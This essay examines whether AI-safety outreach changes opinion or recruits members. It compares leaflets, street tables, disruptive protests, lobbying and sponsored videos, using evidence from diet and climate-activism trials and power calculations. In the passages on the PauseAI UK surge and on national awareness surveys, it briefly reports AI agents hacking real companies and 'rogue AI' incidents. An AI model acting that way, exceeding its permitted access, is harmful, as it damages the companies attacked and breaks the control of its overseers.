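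The data came from meal purchases rather than the students' own reports of what they ate. Students paid with their ID cards, and cashiers recorded whether the main dish contained beef, poultry or fish, or no meat. This produced records of about 200,000 meals over two academic years.

The pamphlet had no detectable overall effect. Students who had not yet received it, or never did, chose meat for about 56% of their meals. The 95% confidence interval for the change over the whole period ran from a fall of 1.9 percentage points to a rise of 1.3, so the pamphlet might have reduced meat eating, but not by much. Students had to sign a consent form to take part, which may have made them read the pamphlet more carefully than they would if someone handed it to them on the street.

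In the first semester, men ate 2.4 points less poultry and fish, and women ate about 1.5 points less beef. Women seemed to eat more poultry and fish instead, so their total meat consumption hardly changed. Both effects disappeared after two months. Haile and colleagues had expected men and women to respond differently, but not in this way, and they doubt that another team would find the same difference.

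The researchers also emailed the students a survey a month later. Only 49% replied, and those who ate less meat were more likely to reply, so a group relying on the survey alone would be misled. Even students who called themselves vegetarians had bought meat for about 17.5% of their meals without the pamphlet's influence. Some may have been buying for friends, but how people describe themselves in a survey is only a rough guide to what they do.

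Readers can also believe that a leaflet changed them when it didn't. In a follow-up to an earlier trial, Vegan Outreach (2014) found that one of its pamphlets was more memorable than the others, and that people who read it were more likely to say it had influenced their diet or thinking. Yet the average change in people's consumption of meat, milk and eggs was no different from the control group's. A comment such as "your flyer really made me think" is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the person's behaviour changed.

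Longer and more vivid material doesn't reliably solve the problem. Faunalytics' *Meeting Meat Eaters Halfway* describes an experiment in which people planned to eat less meat after reading an opinion article or watching footage from farms. Two months later those intentions had faded, and there was no sign that they had eaten less of it. Rethink Priorities' *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* covers three randomised trials with 217 to 574 people each. Viewers found the film convincing, but it didn't reduce their meat consumption in the more rigorous design, even after the researchers added a pledge, help setting goals and a reminder email.

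Lessons in class did better. In one trial, students who heard a 50-minute lecture on food, health and climate change cut the share of their meals containing meat by 6.1 percentage points that semester. According to the Vegan Society's *Research briefing*, other classes heard a lecture on an unrelated topic, and the researchers tracked 49,301 meal purchases. In another trial, philosophy students who read about and discussed the ethics of eating meat cut their share by 6.3 points for several weeks. Haile and colleagues point out that both classes took far longer than reading a pamphlet and that students couldn't easily ignore them. These results favour talks and courses over flyers, though an AI safety group, unlike a lecturer, has to attract its audience.

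The meat trials weren't designed to count recruits, so they don't show whether flyers about AI could bring people into a group. Meat eaters have to resist a habit several times a day, whereas someone handed an AI flyer may only need to give an email address or attend one meeting. That is easier, so a leaflet could recruit a few people even if it changes nothing about their daily lives. Haile and colleagues found hints that the pamphlet mainly affected students who already agreed with it, which would suit a group looking for members better than one trying to convert sceptics. However, they warn that these hints may be due to chance because they tested so many subgroups.

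Far fewer people take even a single easy action than say they will. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but about 3% of the sample signed when they could click through to the petition website at the end of the survey. A volunteer with a clipboard can collect a signature before the person walks away, which should narrow the gap. The gap will be much wider if the volunteer asks people to go home and write to a politician.

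### Disruptive protest

Some AI activists block doors, and others worry that this will turn people against the cause. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff tested this kind of worry in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), which reported six experiments with 3,399 participants, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants learned about moderate or extreme protests by movements such as animal rights campaigners and opponents of abortion or Donald Trump. In one experiment, an invented animal rights group either marched peacefully or broke the law, for example by entering an animal-testing facility.

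*The Activist's Dilemma* describes six experiments in which participants supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics such as blocking highways or damaging property. They considered these actions immoral and identified less with the people who took them. In five of the experiments, their dislike of the protest also made them support the movement's central cause less. This happened largely regardless of their earlier views.

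James Ozden objects that these experiments made every participant learn about a protest, whereas in real life a blocked road gets far more coverage than a polite march, so many more people hear of the cause. He argues in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that an extreme action might do more good overall even if it persuades each viewer less. The objection is sound, but extra attention helps only if the average viewer becomes more favourable or at least starts paying attention to the problem, and a larger audience makes things worse if the average viewer is put off.

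Newer experiments on climate protests suggest that people can dislike the activists without turning against the cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes tests by Jarren Nylund and colleagues on 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Some participants read about a peaceful rally and others about a blockade with spray paint. Both samples thought worse of the activists behind the blockade. British participants who read about the blockade were also more concerned about climate change and more willing to act, and support for the wider movement didn't fall.

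Nylund's team had expected people to judge a protest at a fossil fuel company's headquarters more kindly than one at a shop, but the target made no difference. Stop AI therefore can't assume that the public will forgive a blockade because it is at an AI company's entrance. Nylund also suggests that support for climate action may survive such protests because people already know the problem well and take it seriously. Far fewer people have a settled view on extinction by AI. Many may first hear about it from a news item about an activist chained to a door, and they could easily judge the cause by the activist, so the older experiments may be the better guide for AI on this point.

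Clara Vandeweerdt and a co-author used real news instead of invented stories. They found every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years, up to October 2025, and selected 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They then compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, reports these results:

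| What people were asked | Without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Is the environment one of the UK's top problems? | 13% | +13% |
| Do they support three environmental policies, on average? | 47% | +3% |
| Do they see themselves as an environmentalist? | 54% | −5% |

The changes are probably in percentage points, since a relative rise of 13% on the first question would be less than two points and hard to detect in a sample of this size. The articles had no measurable effect on concern about climate change or on plans to act, unlike the blockade story in Nylund's British sample. Vandeweerdt compared reading about disruption with reading nothing, whereas Nylund's team compared it with reading about a peaceful rally.

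Vandeweerdt leans towards thinking the protests helped overall, because policy support matters more than whether people call themselves environmentalists. A group that needs volunteers might disagree, because recruits have to be willing to identify with the group, and people became less likely to identify as environmentalists.

Follow-up surveys suggest some backlash is temporary. In April 2023, activists from Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* describes national polls taken just before the protest, just after it and six months later. The protest drew much more public attention to animals, but Rogers, Özden and colleagues called the early signals mixed. In a later report on protest tactics, Social Change Lab said disruptive animal rights protests could harm attitudes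 in the short term, but the backlash seemed not to last. Good effects may fade just as fast, and polls without a control group can't separate the backlash or the good effects from the effects of other news.

### Can a radical group help a moderate one?

PauseAI might benefit from Stop AI's blockades even if the public dislikes them. A more extreme group can make a moderate one look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway. Among 1,415 people surveyed before and after the campaign, support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The study had no control group, so people who followed the news that fortnight may simply have become more aware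 of both groups.

Randomised experiments avoid that problem. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain an invented newspaper article about a campaign for more sustainable food at a university, and gave 455 Americans an invented article about a campaign against fracking. Some versions described only peaceful protests and others added a radical group. In Britain, adding the radical group increased support for the moderates, with an effect size of 0.50. In the American experiment, the increase was 0.16 and could have been due to chance.

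The American sample was too small to settle the question. Each version had about 150 readers, enough to reliably detect an effect size of about 0.32. In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, a plan to repeat the experiment, Kane (2025) calculated that he would need 615 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16, but he expected to afford only about 500 in total.

The invented American radicals were also much more extreme than Stop AI. They rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. The article named the moderate and radical groups and described them separately, so readers could easily tell them apart. News readers unfamiliar with AI activism may not notice that PauseAI and Stop AI are different organisations, especially when both appear at the same march. Those readers could then blame the moderates too, instead of seeing them more favourably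 by comparison.

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react to AI protests. The director of Social Change Lab wrote in a Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that there was virtually no empirical research on mobilising people around AI governance. In March 2026 the lab tested messages about different AI worries on 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that extinction motivated people least, but the experiment did not compare kinds of protest. Stop AI and PauseAI could learn a lot from a cheap survey in which people read about a sit-in at OpenAI's door, a legal march or neither.

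### An unfamiliar and less partisan subject

People know less about AI than about elections, meat or immigration. In the control group of the survey by Battiston and colleagues, only 24% chose the correct description of how chatbots work from three options. A randomly assigned pessimistic political statement about AI and automation raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points compared with the control group. People reacted more to statements, whether optimistic or pessimistic, that went against their own outlook, so the statements tended to bring opinions closer together.

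Party loyalty is also less of an obstacle. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes opposition to the data centres behind AI as one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 US midterm elections. People who oppose data centres may not fear extinction from AI, but at least a volunteer doesn't have to overcome a party's official line on the subject.

All this should make opinions about AI easier to move than votes, but perhaps also quicker to change back, as with the science debates at Intelligence Squared. Battiston and colleagues measured policy views in the same survey in which people read the statements, so their study can't show whether the 6.7-point change lasted. If political parties take opposite sides on AI, volunteers may soon find it as hard to persuade people as election canvassers do.

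### A trial for a street table

An AI safety group could test its own conversations using the design of the Miami trial. Volunteers would set up a table with a neutral sign, such as "Student survey, five minutes", because a sign about extinction would influence everyone who came near. People who stopped would agree to take part, leave an email address and answer a few questions on a tablet, with one about AI hidden among others on housing and transport. The tablet would then randomly assign the volunteer to talk about either AI or recycling. The same volunteers should hold both kinds of conversation, for about the same length of time, so that charm and friendliness don't differ between the groups.

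The recycling conversation is a placebo, which lets the researchers compare only people who came to the door. In Miami, only 27% of the chosen voters did. Without a placebo, the researchers would have had to compare everyone they meant to visit with everyone they didn't. The people who never opened the door would have diluted the effect to 27% of its true size, and detecting it would have taken about 13 times as many people.

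About six weeks later, a university partner would email everyone a longer survey with no visible link to the table, again including the question about AI among many others. The researchers should check whether the two groups reply at the same rate, because people who disliked the AI conversation may ignore the email.

Suppose 50% of the recycling group agree at follow-up that AI poses a serious risk of human extinction, and the group wants to detect a rise to 55%. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The standard formula for the number of answers needed in each group is:

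n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the starting share, 0.5, and d is the difference, 0.05. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,568, or about 1,570 people per group. If only one person in five answers the follow-up, the volunteers have to recruit more than 7,800 people per group.

| Difference to detect | Answers needed per group | Recruits per group if one in five answers | Recruits per group if half answer |
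|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 1,960 | 784 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 7,840 | 3,136 |
| 4 points | 2,450 | 12,250 | 4,900 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 49,000 | 19,600 |

The row for four points matches the best result in the later canvassing experiments, so even the five-point target is optimistic for a short chat. At the Australian stall's rate of 34 conversations per outing, recruiting 15,680 people for both groups would take about 460 outings. No local group could manage that alone, but twenty local groups could do it with 23 outings each.

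Two changes would make the trial much smaller. The first is a modest payment, which might persuade half of the people to answer, about the same share as in the college pamphlet trial, where students had a chance to win a $50 gift card. The second is to adjust for what each person said before the conversation. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, this cuts the number of answers needed by about half. With both changes, the trial would need about 3,200 recruits, or 94 outings.

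This design tests the effect of the conversation, but not whether a table with a sign about extinction attracts anybody. To test that, a group could randomly choose which places and days get the table, as in the example of the halls of residence. Comparing the people who stop at an AI table with those who stop at a recycling table would be misleading, because different signs attract different people. Surveying everyone who passes would give a fair comparison but be far too expensive. If one passer-by in ten stops and the conversation moves those people by five points, the average across all passers-by moves by half a point, and detecting that would take about 157,000 answers per group.

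Randomizing by place and day works better for results that a group can count without a survey, such as sign-ups. The analysis has to treat each place and day as one unit, since people on the same corner at the same hour tend to have more in common than people chosen separately. A group therefore learns more from fifty outings with 100 flyers each than from five outings with 1,000 each.

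## Is this outreach worth the effort compared with other advocacy?

Volunteers could write to their member of parliament instead of staffing a street table, and the money for their flyers could help pay for a video. People who worry about extinction from AI disagree sharply about which of these works best, and some think trying to build a public movement is a mistake.

### The case for going to the public

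Supporters of grassroots outreach think politicians won't confront a rich industry until voters make them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions, which found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on the outcome. It argues that money wins when the public isn't paying attention, and that lobbyists lose much of their advantage once an issue can decide elections. About 300 people came to the London march of February 2026, PauseAI's biggest protest until then. A petition with just over 1,800 signatures did stop a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town, but the residents were objecting to a particular building, which is much easier to stop than an international race to build superintelligence.

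Social Change Lab draws its lessons largely from climate activism. Its article *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025) lists five things a movement needs: shared anger, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. Trigger events mostly strengthen movements that already exist. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, Germany's large environmental movement helped organise mass protests, while little happened in many other countries.

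If that is right, tabling in a quiet year could help later by giving worried people a group to join. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in September 2026, after the stories about rogue AI agents, which fits this theory. But they had heard of the danger from the news, and a well-known website with a few staff might have signed up most of them without any tables.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement benefited from using many tactics to pursue one goal, limiting warming. Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular, but the lab credits them with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping more moderate groups win policy changes. Opponents of AI share no such goal. Hollywood writers want protection from AI scripts, and people living near a planned data centre want it built elsewhere. Meeting either demand would not stop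 anyone from building superintelligence.

Street work may also train activists. Someone who has explained AI risk to fifty strangers should find it easier to explain it to a politician, though no group has published figures on this. Marches can show worried people that others share their concern.

PauseAI UK doesn't consider persuading the public to be its strength. It expects progress in AI to frighten people, and wants to organise those who are already frightened. It says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and it hopes for a march of a million people. At that rate, growing from 300 attendees in February 2026 to a million would take nearly twelve doublings, or until about the end of 2032. The group's scenario therefore includes a serious but survivable AI disaster that speeds up this growth.

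### Objections from people who share the worry

In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a blogger named Thane agrees that advocates should turn to the general public but thinks protests came too early. He argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and that a failed first attempt makes the next one harder. If people first hear of extinction by AI from what looks like a fringe protest, they may dismiss the idea for good. He also thinks protests grow by a cascade, in which a few people come even if nobody else does, and their presence encourages people who need a little company, who then encourage others. That can't happen until enough people hold the opinion privately.

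Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones, and that Thane had no evidence of a backlash. She said attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40. Another commenter doubted that a protest movement that had been flat for many months would ever grow. This movement did grow, to nearly 200 people in March 2026 and hundreds in July. AI was in the news far more by then, so the growth could be due to the earlier small protests, as Elmore might argue, or to greater public awareness, as Thane might.

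Thane's objection to early protests hardly applies to street tables, so someone who shares it could still support tabling. He points out that a passing protest tells people very little, whereas a flyer can link to a detailed explanation.

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues against building a movement at all. Useful AI policy changes with the technology, he argues, but movements form around fixed demands and treat changing them as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so he expects a movement against it to drift towards causes with visible results, such as jobs or the environment. The placards about water at the October 2026 walkout suggest that he was right to expect other causes to join in, but they don't show that those causes displaced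 concern about extinction.

He also worries that if a few wealthy donors are found to have paid to create a campaign, politicians may discount even the public support that existed before it. A few thousand campaigners matter to a senator mainly as a sign that many more voters feel the same way. Opponents already make this accusation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The same objection applies at least as strongly to paid videos, while an unpaid volunteer at a table is fairly good evidence that somebody cares.

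Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks AI safety advocates can't avoid mass politics. He told Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape them. Leicht would prefer narrow organisations that speak for young people, artists or workers, which could bring some of the same pressure without tying it to extinction risk.

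Both sides fear that AI will divide voters by party, as climate change did in the United States. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. There is no evidence that activists caused the split, but a campaign that recruits mostly on liberal campuses could widen it.

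### Is outreach changing national opinion?

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans several times to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they name AI, robots or computers without being prompted. Each survey had 300 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Otto Barten reported the awareness figures up to December 2025, and *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* added the latest one.

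| Survey | Aware | Change, in points | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | — | — |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 |
| By late August 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 |

The margin for the last rise comes from the standard formula for two separate samples:

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 points

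The true rise was therefore probably between 3 and 17 points. If awareness hadn't changed, two samples of this size would have less than a 1% chance of differing by ten points or more.

The Observatory also says awareness is rising faster than before, though it calls this more speculative. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month afterwards. The margin of error on the difference, about 1.1 points a month, is larger than the difference itself.

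These margins cover only random sampling error. People who answer surveys for money may hear more about AI than other Americans do, and the Observatory had to decide which answers counted. It calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. By contrast, in a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a communications group, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years across five countries. That survey measured concern rather than awareness, and in a different set of countries, but an activist who quotes only the rising awareness figures is omitting relevant evidence.

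Even if the rise is real, tables and debates can't have produced much of it directly. Ten per cent of American adults is about 26 million people. At 34 conversations per outing, as at the Australian stall, volunteers would need roughly 760,000 outings to speak to that many, and every conversation would have to persuade someone. Reaching the same number through events would take about 80,000 full audiences the size of the one in Amsterdam.

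Activists may have had more influence through the press, since journalists cover marches and hunger strikes. But between the last two surveys AI systems became much more capable, AI agents hacked real companies, and the media reported all of it. This news reached the whole country at once, so there are no comparable groups of Americans who saw only the protests or only the news. Although the Observatory organises debates and could have claimed some credit, it suggests that the causes were faster progress in AI, the "rogue AI summer" and the attention both received.

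### Lobbying

PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, says that protests are the most visible part of the group's work but that volunteer lobbying brought most of its results. He has spent far more time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists than protesting, and built a tool that helps volunteers write to their representatives. He still wants both because, in his experience, protests attract people who then lobby, and a recognisable name helps to get meetings.

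PauseAI UK works in the same way. In August 2025 it published a letter from more than 60 British politicians criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, a complaint it had taken to the company's offices in June. DeepMind hadn't given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute pre-release access to Gemini 3 Pro. That looks like a concession, though the company had also had bad press and may have acted for other reasons. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year on everything it does, including conferences and marches.

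ControlAI has published much more detail. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), about three staff held more than 160 meetings with British politicians in sixteen months, and 125 politicians signed its statement on extinction risk. That comes to about six working days of staff time per meeting and eight per signature. About 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most 78 signatures, so more than a third of the 125 probably came some other way, such as by email. Counting only signatures won in meetings, each took about thirteen days of staff time.

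The assessment is not independent. It was written by members of a community that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The assessment ranks ControlAI's recruitment at or near the top of nine campaigns. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on Britain's EU membership, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in a year. ControlAI had signed up fewer than 50 after sixteen months, though its issue was much less familiar.

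The best example for supporters of a mass movement in the same comparison is the Big Ask, a campaign for a binding climate law that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. ControlAI has helped bring about two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment on emergency shutdowns of AI systems, which the Commons had not yet considered by May 2026.

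Letters from supporters have won ControlAI few politicians' signatures so far. Its British supporters sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. If each tabling session produced two emails, a group would need about 500 sessions to get one signature. Letters can still make an MP more willing to accept a meeting, and a few personal letters may have more influence than a thousand copies of a template.

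Public opinion also helps lobbyists indirectly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reports that politicians pay more attention to an issue when they see that their constituents care about it, so she shows them polls and newspaper articles as evidence. Surveying a thousand people costs far less than building a movement, although politicians may fear organised voters more than a poll result.

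One meeting may not be enough, however. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers need to hear about catastrophic risk several times, from independent people. Its author runs a think tank that does this work, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. Most activists at a street table will never meet any of these policymakers, but they can visit their own MP, and visits from several groups of constituents would provide some of that repetition.

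### Mass media

Video can reach far more people than a table can. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one paid collaboration with a popular creator received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. Those viewers came from the creators' established audiences, so the figures don't show how many people a student group's own videos would reach.

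Abramovitch and Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to measure value for money. They multiplied the minutes people spent watching each channel by scores for the quality of the audience, how well the message came across and how much they themselves agreed with it. Good channels achieved about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. The scores are subjective. One creator of short videos disputed both the viewing figures and the costs, and his corrections raised his result from 18 to 389. Abramovitch and Chen stood by their estimate of his costs.

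*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* makes a more basic objection, that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A viewer can watch for an hour and do nothing afterwards, and nobody has published how many viewers later joined a group.

### Comparing the costs

| Method | Reach | Time per person | Cost | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street table | 34 conversations at the Australian stall | A few minutes | About $100 for 100 flyers, plus volunteers' time | 2 selfies for a petition | Whether anyone's opinion changed |
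| Public debate | 320 tickets in Amsterdam | An evening | About €26 or €46 a seat, with staff time | Both MPs asked to meet again | How many came; any survey |
| Short video | Typically 200–2,000 views for the street interviewer | Often under a minute | 18 or 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, for one creator | Views | What viewers did next |
| Meeting with a legislator | One politician, sometimes with staff | About 45 minutes | About six days of staff time | Nearly half sign | Whether signatories vote for a law |

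A rough calculation shows why minutes per dollar shouldn't be the only basis for choosing between kinds of outreach. Suppose two volunteers run a table for three hours, each volunteer's time is worth $20 an hour, and they use $100 of flyers. If they have 34 four-minute conversations, they get about 0.6 minutes of conversation per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that people have watched 31.6 million minutes of videos by Robert Miles, the best-known maker of AI safety videos, at a cost of about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. If a ControlAI adviser costs £5,000 a month, a meeting costs about £1,500, or £33 a minute (0.03 minutes per pound).

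Meetings do very poorly by that measure, yet they have the best record of getting people in power to act. A minute at a table would have to be worth about fifty minutes of video to justify its cost. That seems unlikely for teaching strangers about the risk, but more plausible for recruiting, because a volunteer can invite someone to a meeting that evening and offer to walk there with them.

Volunteers' time also can't fund outreach such as a SciShow sponsorship, so for a small group the realistic alternative to a table is usually writing to politicians or visiting one. If the group already has enough members to arrange a visit, it should probably do that first, and use tables when it needs more people.

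### What each side would have to show

Supporters of a movement need to show that concern turns into action. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In the November elections, though, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for everything else.

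CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community, but a candidate could satisfy them by moving a data centre to another county, without addressing AI safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, so PauseAI can't count everyone who is worried about AI as a supporter of a halt. Better evidence of electoral pressure would be a legislator who lost votes over AI safety itself, or who changed position because they expected to lose them.

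Letters and membership are easier to count. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* says more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain sent over 160,000 messages to lawmakers through its website, about five each. Pledges are a weaker sign of action. Greenpeace's British campaign for climate voters collected 223,737 pledges but only 10,315 emails to candidates, fewer than one for every twenty pledges. Street groups would have a stronger case if they could show that recruiting someone who writes letters, or is still a member a year later, costs less at a table than through a video.

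Thane would need evidence that people who first heard of AI risk from a protest were harder to persuade afterwards than people who first read about it in an article. Leicht would need to show that politicians discount letters from constituents once they learn who funded the campaign. Researchers could test this by showing legislative staff the same letters with and without that information.

Lobbyists have to show that signatures lead to votes, because a backbencher can sign a statement with little effort or risk. ControlAI could randomise the order in which it invites the politicians it hasn't yet approached, then compare how those invited early and those still waiting speak and vote on AI. Campaigners who favour video could run sponsored clips in randomly chosen regions, then compare the numbers of letters and new members from those regions with the numbers from the rest.
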